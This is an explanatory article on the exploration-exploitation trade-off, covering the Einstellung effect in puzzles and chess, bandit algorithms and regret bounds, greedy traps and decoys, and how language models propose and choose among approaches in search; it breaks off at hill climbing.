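# The exploration-exploitation trade-off in reasoning and search: how over-exploitation leaves capable systems with locally optimal answers

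## What exploration, exploitation and over-exploitation mean

The exploration-exploitation trade-off is the problem of dividing limited effort between the best option found so far and options that might turn out to be better. It arises wherever the main way to learn about the options is to try them, as when a doctor chooses between an established drug and a promising new one, a company decides whether to refine its product or start another, or a computer program searches for faster code. The familiar option brings a fairly predictable return, while trying an unfamiliar one usually brings less but occasionally reveals a better option that changes every later choice.

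### The Einstellung effect

Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes water-jar puzzles that the American psychologist Abraham Luchins gave volunteers in 1942. In one, they had to measure out exactly 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. They could do this by filling the largest jar, pouring off 21, then pouring off 3 twice. After several puzzles that the same method solved, Luchins asked for 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3, and most volunteers missed it. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the short method solves. Many volunteers called it impossible, although people who had skipped the practice solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set, in which a familiar, workable solution keeps people from finding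 a better one.

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first puzzle made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 students to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice puzzles. Without practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two puzzles that allowed either method. After one practice puzzle 22% did, and after ten nobody did. Every student in the ten-puzzle group still found the short method as soon as the long one stopped working, and most students (57%) failed to find it at that point only after forty practice puzzles. Luchins was therefore wrong about practice, and students with moderate amounts of it missed the short method because the long one kept working.

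The effect also occurs in experts. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes experiments in which chess players looked for the shortest win on a board with two solutions. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows. The other was less familiar but took three moves. A second board differed by one bishop, which blocked the smothered mate and left the three-move win intact. Stronger players tried both boards, while weaker players tried only the second.

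| Skill level (standard deviations above the average player) | Found the short win, familiar win available | Found the short win, familiar win blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Master (5) | 50% | 100% |
| Master (4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (2) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (1) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (0) | not tested | 0% |

A familiar idea thus lowered these players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game. Some of the effect carried over to the second board, where experts who had already struggled with the first needed 78 seconds, while comparable experts who had not seen the first needed 37.

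The players who missed the short win said they were looking for it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded their eye movements and found that their gaze stayed on features of the solution they already had. According to Scientific American, when the researchers revealed that the short win had been there all along, one player answered, "It is a different problem; it must be."

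Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the test with 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but second-best, 8 players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. This fits the results for the students in the ten-puzzle group, because people can see when a first idea is bad but get no sign that anything is wrong when it is fairly good.

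### Candidates, approaches and local optima

A *candidate* is one concrete answer that can be scored. In the chess example, it is a sequence of moves, and shorter wins score higher. An *approach* is the idea that a family of candidates shares, such as the smothered mate. The *budget* is the fixed amount of trials, time or other resources that the solver may use, which for the chess players was minutes of attention. *Exploitation* means using a trial on whatever looks best on present evidence, such as checking the smothered mate again. *Exploration* means using a trial on something that looks worse or is little known, because the result may improve later choices. A player who turns to the other squares is exploring, with no reason yet to expect much from them.

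The smothered mate is also something like a *local optimum*, an answer that no small change improves, although a quite different answer is better. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) formally defines a search problem as a set of possible solutions, a function f that scores them, and a neighbourhood N(b), the set of solutions that count as one step away from b. If higher scores are better, b is a local optimum when f(b) ≥ f(b′) for every b′ in N(b), and a global optimum when the same inequality holds for every possible solution b′.

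Whether an answer is a local optimum depends on how N defines a small change. Take the recipe 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, and let a small change mean dropping, adding or replacing one pour. No such change gives another recipe that leaves 20 units in the jar, so this one is a local optimum. If a small change may also mean starting from a different jar, then 23 − 3 is a neighbour and the longer recipe is no longer a local optimum. *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (2019) makes the same point about strings of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a rucksack has room for one of two items, worth 3 and 5, and holds the one worth 3. Changing one decision at a time either empties the rucksack or overfills it, but swapping the two items in a single move gives the better answer. A claim that a search "got stuck in a local optimum" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which moves were available.

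Approaches raise a similar difficulty, since someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which uses "principle" for what this text calls an approach, distinguishes two ways a search can freeze. Either the candidates stop changing, or new candidates keep arriving but all vary the same few ideas. Two of the paper's examples of approaches come from software for graphics processors, where a program can pad its data into one large batch or split the data into blocks and merge the partial results. Dozens of versions that differ in block size may look like an active search but still use one approach.

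### Over-exploitation

Exploitation is usually sensible. There is no need to reinvent a method for every familiar task, and in a real game a forced win in five moves is as good as a win in three. The smothered mate counts as a mistake only because the instructions asked for the shortest win. So *over-exploitation* has to be defined by a comparison. A system over-exploits when it gives so little of its budget to alternatives that it would do better on average if it divided the same budget differently.

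Suppose a system has 20 independent attempts at a problem and can tell when an attempt is correct. Approach A succeeds 2% of the time and approach B 20%. If the system makes 19 attempts with A and one with B, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁹ × 0.8, or about 46%. An even split raises that to 91%, so the 19-to-1 split is over-exploitation. If B instead succeeds only 1% of the time, the 19-to-1 split gives about 33% and the even split 26%, so favouring A is the better policy of the two. In bandit theory, the mathematics of repeated choices among uncertain options, such losses are measured as *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

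The definition includes the words "on average" because, after a failed run, anyone can point to the attempt that would have worked and a better way to have divided the budget. It compares ways of dividing the budget by their average results over many runs, before anyone knows how a given run will turn out.

A poor result counts as over-exploitation only if a better answer was within the system's reach. In the chess table, Candidate Masters missed the short win on the first board but all found it on the second, so they were capable of finding it. Class C players missed it even with the distraction removed, and it is not obvious that redirecting their attention would have helped. Sometimes no better answer exists. One task used by Ran and colleagues is to choose the 4 members of a 62-member dolphin network whose average state best tracks that of the whole. Every possible choice can be checked,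 which gives the true optimum, so a run that reaches it and then stalls for the rest of its budget has not over-exploited. For problems too large to enumerate, Ran and colleagues measure a *reference gap*, the distance between a run's best result and a better one known to be attainable. If the gap is small, they do not diagnose a collapse of the search, however long the stall.

The system must also be able to recognize the better answer when it finds it. Of the 16 players who chose the second-best move in Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, two experts and four novices wrongly thought that it could lead to checkmate. Their mistake came at least partly from misjudging the move they chose, which more searching would not necessarily correct. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, since an agent may explore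 thoroughly and then fail to use what it found.

Finally, to count as over-exploitation, too little effort must have gone to finding the better answer. The players' eye movements are better evidence of this than their own reports, which were sincere but mistaken. However, Sheridan and Reingold warn that looking time alone can overstate fixation, because players who had found the best move sometimes went back to the familiar squares to plan around it. These players made more frequent, shorter visits, which helped distinguish them from the players who were stuck.

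The chess experiments nearly meet the definition. The second board shows that the short win was within the players' reach, any chess player can see that three moves are fewer than five, and the gaze recordings show where attention went. But the researchers changed the board, not how the players divided their effort. The results strongly suggest that the same players would have found the short win on the first board if they had spent more time on other squares, though none of these studies tested this directly.

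### How a language model produces and tries out answers

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at an early word and end in different answers.

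*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a model draws each token. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5, and 75% and 25% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the likelier token approaches 100%. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it does not necessarily make a model explore different approaches. It may produce forty wordings of one proof by induction and no other kind of proof. Ran and colleagues tested optimizers built on language models and found that raising the temperature and similar remedies gave limited and inconsistent benefits.

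A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Each token depends on the text before it, so an idea in the first lines influences everything after. The *context window* is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the question, its own reasoning and any results. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It issues a command, such as running a program or searching the web, and chooses the next one after the result enters its context. An agent's budget may be a number of tool calls or hours, while the budget for a single answer is usually a number of tokens.

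*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this dependence on earlier text to the way one idea brings related ideas to a person's mind. It suggests that a list of product ideas that starts with sensors may go on combining sensors with other features. The analogy does not establish a shared mechanism, but it does explain the interest in the *restart*, a fresh attempt made without access to the earlier ones. The chess experts who came to the second board without having struggled with the first were in a similar position.

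*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by scoring its actions and adjusting its internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers train language models this way by sampling many attempts at, say, a mathematics problem and reinforcing those that reach the right answer. The trade-off also arises in training, because training can only reinforce what the model happens to try.

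### Allocation and proposal

Exploring involves two abilities that are easy to confuse. *Allocation* is how a system divides its effort among alternatives, and *proposal* is which alternatives it can think of at all. Bilalić and colleagues note that people who hear the names of some American states and then try to recall the rest remember fewer than people who heard none. They may try hard to think of other names and still fail. In chess the two abilities are hard to separate, since a player who never looks at a square is unlikely to think of a move there.

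Researchers can test exploration and exploitation separately in language models. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) asked models to suggest a short list of options from a huge set, such as possible titles for a scientific abstract. An ordinary bandit algorithm could then divide trials among the options on the list. The models' lists were far better than those from methods without a language model. Harris and Slivkins also gave models a record of past choices and rewards and asked for the best next choice. With five options and no other information, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed to name the one with the best average, while the newer GPT-5-mini was always right. When the best choice depended on changing circumstances, every model up to GPT-5.2 did worse on the harder tasks than a simple linear regression, which fits a straight-line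 relationship to data. These models were better at suggesting options than at using past results to choose among them.

*Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) supplies notation for the distinction. For each approach i, π_i is the probability that the model's next attempt uses it, and θ_i is the probability that such an attempt succeeds, so a single attempt succeeds with probability Σ π_i θ_i. A model can fail because θ_i is low for every approach, meaning it lacks skill, or because π_i is low for the approach with the highest θ_i. If that π_i is 5%, twenty independent attempts include the good approach at least once about 64% of the time, and a user who notices it can devote more attempts to it. If it is one in a million, no realistic division of twenty attempts will help, and the idea has to come from elsewhere, such as a hint, a different model or further training.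 In the first case the model may be over-exploiting, and in the second it has a proposal problem, even though both can produce the same record of twenty attempts at one idea.

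## How bandit algorithms divide trials, and why a greedy one gets stuck

The example of 20 attempts divided between two approaches assumed the solver knew both success rates. Normally a solver has to estimate them, and each attempt used to estimate one approach's rate is unavailable for the other approach. Bandit theory studies this conflict in a simple form, where the options stay the same and every trial returns a score.

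### The two-coin problem and regret

The mathematician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). A player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, chooses which coin to use for each toss, and wins a dollar for each head. Only the winnings count, so the player never has to declare which coin is better.

Robbins compared rules by how much a player loses per toss, on average in the long run, by not knowing which coin is better. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps it can lose 50 cents a toss, when one coin always lands heads and the other never does. A player who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most 17.2 cents. The worst case is when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads 58.6% of the time, because the player leaves the good coin after every tail and wastes a toss on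 the bad one before returning. The loss per toss doesn't shrink with more tosses, because the rule uses only the latest result.

Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero for any pair of coins. The player tosses the first coin on a fixed, increasingly sparse schedule (for example, tosses 1, 10, 100 and so on) and the second coin on another (2, 20, 200 and so on), and otherwise tosses whichever coin has the better average so far. The scheduled tosses never stop, so the player eventually learns both averages accurately, but they become so rare that the loss they add per toss shrinks to zero.

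Theorists call this the *multi-armed bandit* problem and call the options *arms*. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with several arms, since the ordinary one-armed machine is "as effective as human bandits in separating the victim from his money". They measure a rule by its regret:

R_n = nμ* − E[S_n] = Σ_j (μ* − μ_j) × E[T_n(j)]

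Here μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ_j that of arm j. S_n is the total reward after n trials, T_n(j) is the number of them given to arm j, and E denotes an average over chance. Each trial of a worse arm therefore increases regret by the difference between the best arm's average payoff and that arm's. If one arm succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, a player who gives the 50% arm 200 of 1,000 trials has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20 successes.

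Robbins's loss per toss is regret divided by the number of trials, n. If it shrinks to zero as n grows, regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than n. With *linear* regret, the player keeps losing a fixed average amount per trial. Regret suits a doctor, for whom every patient matters, better than a search that needs only one good final answer. Such a search is usually judged by *simple regret*, which is how far the option finally chosen falls short of the best one.

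### The lowest regret a good rule can have

Even a very good rule has some regret, and Lai and Robbins proved how much. Their theorem covers any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of n, whatever the arms' payoffs are. For such a rule,

lim inf R_n / ln n ≥ Σ_j (μ* − μ_j) / I(θ_j, θ*)

as n grows, where the sum runs over the worse arms and θ_j and θ* describe the payoffs of arm j and the best arm. For arms that either succeed or fail, with success rates p and q,

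I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This number measures how much evidence one trial of an arm with success rate p gives, on average, that its rate is not q. The rule must try each worse arm at least about ln n / I times, so its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

If one arm succeeds 50% of the time and the other 60%, I is about 0.0204 and the worse arm needs about 49 ln n trials. That is 338 trials in a run of 1,000 and 677 in a run of a million. If the better arm succeeds 90% of the time, I is about 0.51 and the worse arm needs only 14 trials in a run of 1,000.

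The proof shows why a good rule cannot simply drop an arm that looks bad. Suppose an arm succeeds 50% of the time, and imagine a second world in which it succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time and is the best arm. There, a good rule must play the arm almost always, so the probability that it gives the arm only a few trials must be roughly 1 in n or less. But a few trials barely distinguish the two worlds. After m trials, the results are typically only about e^(m × I) times as likely in the real world as in the imagined one. When m is below ln n / I, that factor is smaller than n, too small to make such an improbable event likely. So the rule must almost always give the arm at least about ln n / I trials in the real world too.

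The theorem concerns long runs. For a run of 100 trials, the formula 49 ln n gives 226 trials of the worse arm, more than the run contains. The theorem also does not apply to a rule that does well on some problems and terribly on others. For example, a player who always picks the left-hand arm has no regret when that arm is the best.

### Four algorithms

The simplest way to explore and then exploit is *explore-then-commit*. The player tries each arm m times and plays the arm with the higher average for the rest of the run. A small m risks committing to the wrong arm, and a large m wastes trials on the worse one. For two arms whose payoffs vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, the course notes *Explore-then-Commit (ETC)* derive the value of m that minimizes a bound on regret:

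m* = (4/Δ²) × ln(nΔ²/4), where Δ is the gap between the arms.

If the gap is 0.5, this gives 29 trials of each arm in a run of 100, 66 in a run of 1,000 and 103 in a run of 10,000. Halving the gap raises the number for a run of 1,000 from 66 to 176. But the player has to know the gap to choose m, and anyone who knew which arm was better by that amount would not need to explore. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) reports that the method does worse in very long runs than rules that keep adjusting after every trial, and shows that a second round of exploration and commitment removes this disadvantage.

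*UCB1*, which dates from 2002, uses no separate exploration phase. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". After trying every arm once, the player computes an index for each arm i,

index = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n_i),

where t is the total number of trials so far and n_i the number that went to arm i. The player then tries the arm with the highest index. Suppose arm A has 8 successes in 10 trials and arm B has 1 in 3. With t = 13, the index of A is 0.80 + 0.72 = 1.52 and the index of B is 0.33 + 1.31 = 1.64. UCB1 tries B, although a greedy rule would stay with A.

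If that trial of B fails, the indices become 1.53 for A and 1.40 for B, so UCB1 goes back to A. Each further trial of A shrinks A's bonus, while B's bonus grows slowly with the logarithm of t. If A goes on succeeding about 80% of the time, B's index overtakes A's after four more trials, and UCB1 tries B again. UCB1 tries a poor arm less and less often as its record accumulates, but it never stops trying it entirely.

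The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how likely an average of independent results is to stray far from its true value. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) explains that when the number of trials T is fixed in advance and the bonus uses ln T, every arm's true average stays below its index throughout the run with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Once a worse arm has had 8 ln T / Δ² trials, its bonus is at most half the gap Δ, and its index is very probably below the best arm's true average, and so below the best arm's index. The number of wasted trials therefore grows only logarithmically with T. This guarantee is loose, since for the 60% and 50% arms it allows 800 ln T trials of the worse arm, 16 times the Lai–Robbins minimum.

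*Thompson sampling*, from 1933, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The player keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any trials, the distribution after S successes and F failures is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), which narrows as results come in. At each step the player draws one random rate from each arm's distribution and tries the arm with the highest draw. With the records above, the distributions are Beta(9, 3) for A and Beta(2, 3) for B, so the player tries B 1 time in 13.

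The British statistician John Gittins found an exactly optimal rule for one version of the problem. In this version, the trials never end, each reward is worth a fixed fraction of what it would have been worth a trial earlier, and the player starts with a probability distribution over each arm's payoff. Every arm then has a number, its *Gittins index*, which depends only on that arm's record. The index is the guaranteed payment per trial at which the player would be indifferent between taking that payment from now on and trying the arm at least once more, with the right to switch to the payment later. The rule is to always play the arm with the highest index.

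*Gittens Index* (2019), which misspells Gittins's name, reproduces some values from his 1979 paper for a discount of 0.75 per trial. The table pairs each value with the results an arm would need to produce to have it, if all success rates are assumed equally likely at the start.

| Results so far | Estimated success rate | Gittins index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.621 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.576 |
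| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.50 | 0.555 |
| 1 success | 0.67 | 0.747 |
| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0.426 |

Three of these arms have the same estimated success rate, and the untried one has the highest index because its true rate is the most uncertain. A player with this discount should therefore prefer an untried arm, with an expected success rate of 0.5, to an arm known to succeed 60% of the time. But the Gittins rule stays with arm A here, because A's index is at least its estimated success rate of 0.75, while arm B, with 1 success in 3, has an index of 0.464. Thompson sampling also usually stays with A, while UCB1 explores.

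### How a greedy rule gets stuck for ever

A greedy rule always plays the arm with the best average so far. If one arm succeeds with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and the player tries each once before following the rule, there is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance that the 60% arm fails and the 50% arm succeeds, which leaves their averages at 0 and 1. The 50% arm's average soon falls, but because of its first success, it is still at least 1/N after N trials. The 60% arm's average stays at 0 unless it is tried again, so the greedy rule keeps playing the 50% arm forever.

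In these runs, each of the remaining n − 2 trials costs 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 successes on average. Regret across all runs is therefore at least

R_n ≥ 0.2 × 0.1 × (n − 2) = 0.02 (n − 2),

which is linear. That makes about 20 lost successes in 1,000 trials and 20,000 in a million, where the Lai–Robbins formula gives 68. The loss is also very uneven. A player in the unlucky fifth of runs loses a tenth of a success on every trial, and nothing in the results of the 50% arm reveals it.

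The 20% figure includes only the most direct route to the mistake. If both arms fail at first and the player breaks the tie at random until one succeeds, the 50% arm succeeds first about 45% of the time, and the player gets stuck on it in the same way. This adds another 9 percentage points.

A longer warm-up makes the trap less likely but does not remove it. If the player tries each arm five times first, the 60% arm has about a 1% chance of failing every time, and the 50% arm almost certainly succeeds at least once. The total risk of getting stuck is higher, because less extreme bad luck can have the same result. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of warm-up trials, there is a problem on which a greedy rule has linear regret. The best m in explore-then-commit therefore has to grow with the length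 of the run.

Thompson sampling and UCB1 keep exploring, so they recover from the same bad start, in which the 60% arm fails once and the 50% arm succeeds once. Thompson sampling picks the 60% arm on the next trial with probability 1/6. UCB1 returns to the 60% arm by the seventh trial at the latest, even if the 50% arm has succeeded every time until then.

### Decoys and self-identifiability

In these examples, a trial of one arm reveals nothing about the other, but real options are often related. For instance, two similar doses of a drug probably work about equally well, so results for one are evidence about the other. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when such relationships keep a greedy player from getting stuck.

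In their model, the player knows a set F of possible *reward functions*, one of which, f*, is true. Each function assigns an average payoff to every arm. After every trial, the greedy algorithm finds the function in F that best fits the results so far and plays the arm with the highest average payoff under that function.

If a greedy player knows that the success rates of the 60% and 50% arms add up to 110%, it won't stay stuck on the 50% arm. It will learn that arm's rate, calculate that the other rate is 60%, and switch without any deliberate exploration. Slivkins and colleagues call an inferior arm *self-identifiable* if knowing its average payoff is enough to prove that it is inferior. A problem is self-identifiable if every inferior arm is.

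Now suppose that the player knows nothing about the sum. The true rates are 0.6 and 0.5, but the function that assigns 0.4 to the first arm and 0.5 to the second is also in F. It is what Slivkins and colleagues call a *decoy*. A decoy is a reward function f_dec whose best arm, a_dec, satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*),

where a* is the arm that is really best. The decoy is right about the payoff of the arm it recommends and wrong about some other arm. A player who follows the decoy tries the second arm, expects a success rate of 0.5, and gets a success rate of 0.5. More trials make this estimate more precise, and the estimate is correct. The player's error concerns the first arm, and no number of trials of the second arm can expose it. The students in the water-jar experiments were in a similar position. Their long recipe kept giving the right quantity, as it would have done if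 no shorter recipe existed.

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. Slivkins and colleagues proved that in this case the greedy algorithm's regret grows at most logarithmically, however the warm-up went. If there is a decoy and the player starts with one trial of each arm, then with some positive probability p_dec the greedy algorithm plays the decoy arm for ever. After a warm-up of T_0 trials, its regret at trial t is at least

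(t − T_0) × p_dec × (f*(a*) − f*(a_dec)).

The proof combines two chance events. During the warm-up, each of the other arms gives rewards close to what the decoy predicts. On every trial after that, the decoy arm's average reward stays close to its true value. The events are independent because they involve different arms, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both occur. When they do, the decoy remains the best fit.

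The greedy algorithm's successes are better explained by easy problems than by its strategy. Slivkins and colleagues show that on a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm succeeds if it stops playing arms it has identified, with high confidence, as inferior. Such problems are uncommon in the families they examined. When the payoff is a weighted sum of an arm's features, or when all we know is that similar arms have similar payoffs, almost every problem has a decoy.

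A greedy algorithm does better in some *contextual* bandits, where the player sees a description of the situation before each choice, as a doctor sees a patient's age and symptoms. If payoffs are a weighted sum of known features and the situations vary enough, the data from greedy choices is varied, and the player can learn all the weights from it. With too little variation in the situations, decoys can reappear.

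The theorem's weak point is that it guarantees only that p_dec is positive, and the proven minimum is extremely small when the candidate functions differ only slightly. Regret that grows linearly but very slowly may not matter in a run of realistic length.

A greedy algorithm can also do well when another algorithm explores. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) proves that a greedy algorithm's total regret can stay below a constant if it learns from an exploring algorithm's trials as well as its own. An experiment that runs both algorithms on shared data would therefore make the greedy one look much better than it is alone.

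### Groups of short-sighted learners

Greedy players benefit from other people's exploration, but a large group of them often still fails to solve the problem. When customers choose between two products by reading earlier customers' reviews, each has a reason to pick the one with the better record, so together they act as one greedy algorithm. In the familiar explanation of herd behaviour, people copy each other because they cannot see the private information behind earlier choices. Here, as *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) points out, everyone sees all past choices and results. The group fails because no member gains from exploring on behalf of later ones.

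Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether a little self-interested exploration would be enough. In their model, each person sees the complete history and makes m choices in a row between two arms, with the option to skip a turn. Trying an arm carries a small penalty. Someone with several turns has a reason to explore, because an early success with a doubtful arm can improve the later turns. A steady stream of newcomers might therefore produce plenty of exploration.

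For every fixed m and every starting distribution over the arms' success rates in the model, if the cost of a trial is small enough, there is a positive probability that the group tries the better arm only a few times and then abandons it. Regret averaged over all possible success rates is therefore linear. This holds whether people care about their total reward, their best result or their worst.

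The argument depends on how much a visitor can learn in m turns. Suppose that m is 3, that all success rates were equally likely at the start, and that the better arm failed on its first four trials. Its estimated success rate is then 1/6, and two successes in a row would raise it only to 3/8. If the other arm's estimate is about 1/2, even those two successes would not change the visitor's choice on the third turn, so exploring is not worthwhile. Every later visitor has the same data on the better arm and faces the same calculation. For a single player with thousands of turns, the same four failures would be weak evidence, and trying the arm again would use only a small share of the turns.

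One exception is when payoffs involve no chance and each person cares only about the better of two results. The first person then tries both arms, and everyone learns which is better. Banihashem and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of failure that shrinks exponentially as people get more turns, but they leave open whether the probability itself also shrinks exponentially.

### How the number of remaining trials changes the best choice

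The newcomers in this model explore too little for the group's good, though each may be acting sensibly with only three turns. The best amount of exploration depends on how many trials remain for using what is learned.

For example, a player might know that one arm succeeds 60% of the time and have never tried a second, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The second arm's expected rate is 50%, so trying it once gives up 0.1 successes on average. If it succeeds, which happens half the time, its estimated rate rises to 2/3, or 0.067 above the first arm's. Otherwise the player returns to the first arm. Trying the second arm once therefore adds an average of about 0.033 successes to each later trial, which makes up the loss after three trials.

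Working through every possible sequence shows that, with three trials left, staying with the known arm yields exactly 1.80 successes on average, and starting with the untried arm yields 1.78. With four left, starting with the untried arm is better, at 2.43 against 2.40. If the known arm succeeded 90% of the time, the player would need many more remaining trials before the untried arm became the better choice.

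With one trial left, exploiting is always optimal, because there is no later choice that new information could improve. The same is true earlier in a run if no result of further exploration could change the final choices. This is why a good player explores more at the beginning of a run and less towards the end. UCB1 does not follow this pattern, because its formula includes the number of trials so far but not the number remaining. The Gittins index accounts for the future by discounting later rewards. A discount factor of 0.75 is equivalent to a 25% chance that the run ends after each trial, so the player can expect four trials in total. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) studies a version for runs of known length, proves its regret is close to the best possible, and finds in experiments that it improves on UCB and Thompson sampling.

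Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, used the same reasoning to defend nearly greedy rules. They split a greedy rule's regret into the loss from runs that settle on a worse arm, which grows with the number of trials T (the *horizon*), and the one-off loss from trying worse arms before abandoning them. Rules that never stop exploring avoid settling permanently on a worse arm, but they lose reward by exploring in every run, including the many in which a greedy rule would have picked the right arm anyway.

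Their remedy gives every arm a head start. The player ranks arms by

(successes + α) / (trials + β)

and always plays the highest. The numbers α and β act as imaginary successes and trials, and setting both to zero gives the plain greedy rule. A large α keeps a disappointing arm in contention for longer. This reduces the probability of a permanent mistake exponentially, while the cost of the early trials rises only in proportion.

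If T is below a certain threshold, no head start improves the bound that Zhou and colleagues derive for regret, and plain greed is best by that measure. For two arms, their formula for the threshold reduces to

T_0 = p_1(1 − p_1) / Δ²,

where p_1 is the success rate of the better arm and Δ the gap. For the 60% and 50% arms this is 0.24/0.01 = 24 trials. Beyond that, with β = 0, the best head start is 1.2 × ln(T/24) imaginary successes, which is about 4.5 for a run of 1,000 trials and 7.2 for 10,000. If the worse arm succeeds 58% of the time instead of 50%, the threshold rises to 600, because settling on an arm that is almost as good costs very little. Explore-then-commit behaves in the same way. Its formula gives no exploration at all when n is 4/Δ² or less, which is 16 trials for a gap of 0.5.

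These thresholds come from upper bounds on regret, and calculating them requires knowing the success rates. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions that estimate the rates during play. In simulations, their adjusted greedy rules matched or outperformed Thompson sampling and other leading algorithms over a wide range of problems and run lengths. This is compatible with the Lai–Robbins theorem, which covers only rules that remain good however long the run becomes. For any fixed α and β, regret eventually grows linearly. In simulated runs of 5,000 trials it appeared to level off, because permanent mistakes had become so rare that their effect was hard to see on that scale.

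## Searching for one best answer: local optima, trees, stopping and restarts

In the bandit problems so far, every trial counted towards the total reward. When a mathematician looks for a proof or an engineer looks for a faster program, only the final answer counts, and failed attempts only take time.

### Simple regret and best-arm identification

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the example of a company comparing formulas for a skin cream. The company does not mind how badly some of them perform in the laboratory, as long as it sells the best one. The company's loss is the simple regret,

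r_n = μ* − μ_J,

where J is the arm it recommends after n trials.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the regret a rule guarantees during the trials, the larger its simple regret must be on some problems. With UCB1, whose regret grows like ln n, simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n, whereas it falls exponentially if the player divides the trials evenly among the arms. The difference comes from bad luck on the best arm. An arm that succeeds 60% of the time fails on m trials in a row with probability 0.4^m. A low-regret rule may give such an unlucky arm only about ln n trials, so the chance that it fails on all of them shrinks only as a power of n. An even split gives every arm a fixed share of the trials, so that chance shrinks exponentially.

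In a run of 1,000 trials with the 60% and 50% arms, an even split loses 50 successes and leaves about a 0.07% chance that the worse arm has the better average at the end. Giving the worse arm only 338 trials, the Lai–Robbins number, loses 34 successes but raises that chance to about 0.13%. In a run of 10,000, the chance is less than one in a billion billion for the even split and about one in 60,000 for the Lai–Robbins split. With two arms and this many trials, the difference hardly matters in practice. Bubeck and colleagues also found that in short and moderate runs, rules built for low regret can pick better final arms than an even split, which keeps testing arms that are plainly bad.

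*Best-arm identification* is the stricter version of the task, in which any arm but the best counts as a failure. One method, Successive Rejects, works in K − 1 phases for K arms. It tries all the surviving arms equally often in each phase and then drops the one with the lowest average. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives its simple regret as roughly exp(−c n / (H ln K)), where c is a constant and

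H = Σ 1/Δ_i²,

summed over the worse arms, with Δ_i the gap between arm i and the best. For one 60% arm and three 50% arms, H is 300. If one of the three succeeds 59% of the time instead, H jumps to 10,200, because almost all the difficulty now lies in telling 60% from 59%. Yet confusing those two costs only 0.01. As *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes, the probability of picking the wrong arm always gives an upper bound on simple regret, but in a case like this the bound is very loose. Someone who needs a good answer, not provably the best one, has an easier problem.

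### Hill climbing and simulated annealing

A problem solver also usually lacks the complete list of arms that a bandit player starts with. Twenty yes-or-no decisions make 1,048,576 candidates, more than most solvers have the budget to try even once. The score is often exact too, as when a program passes or fails its tests, so trying the same candidate again reveals nothing. The solver has to use the candidates already scored to guess where better ones might be.

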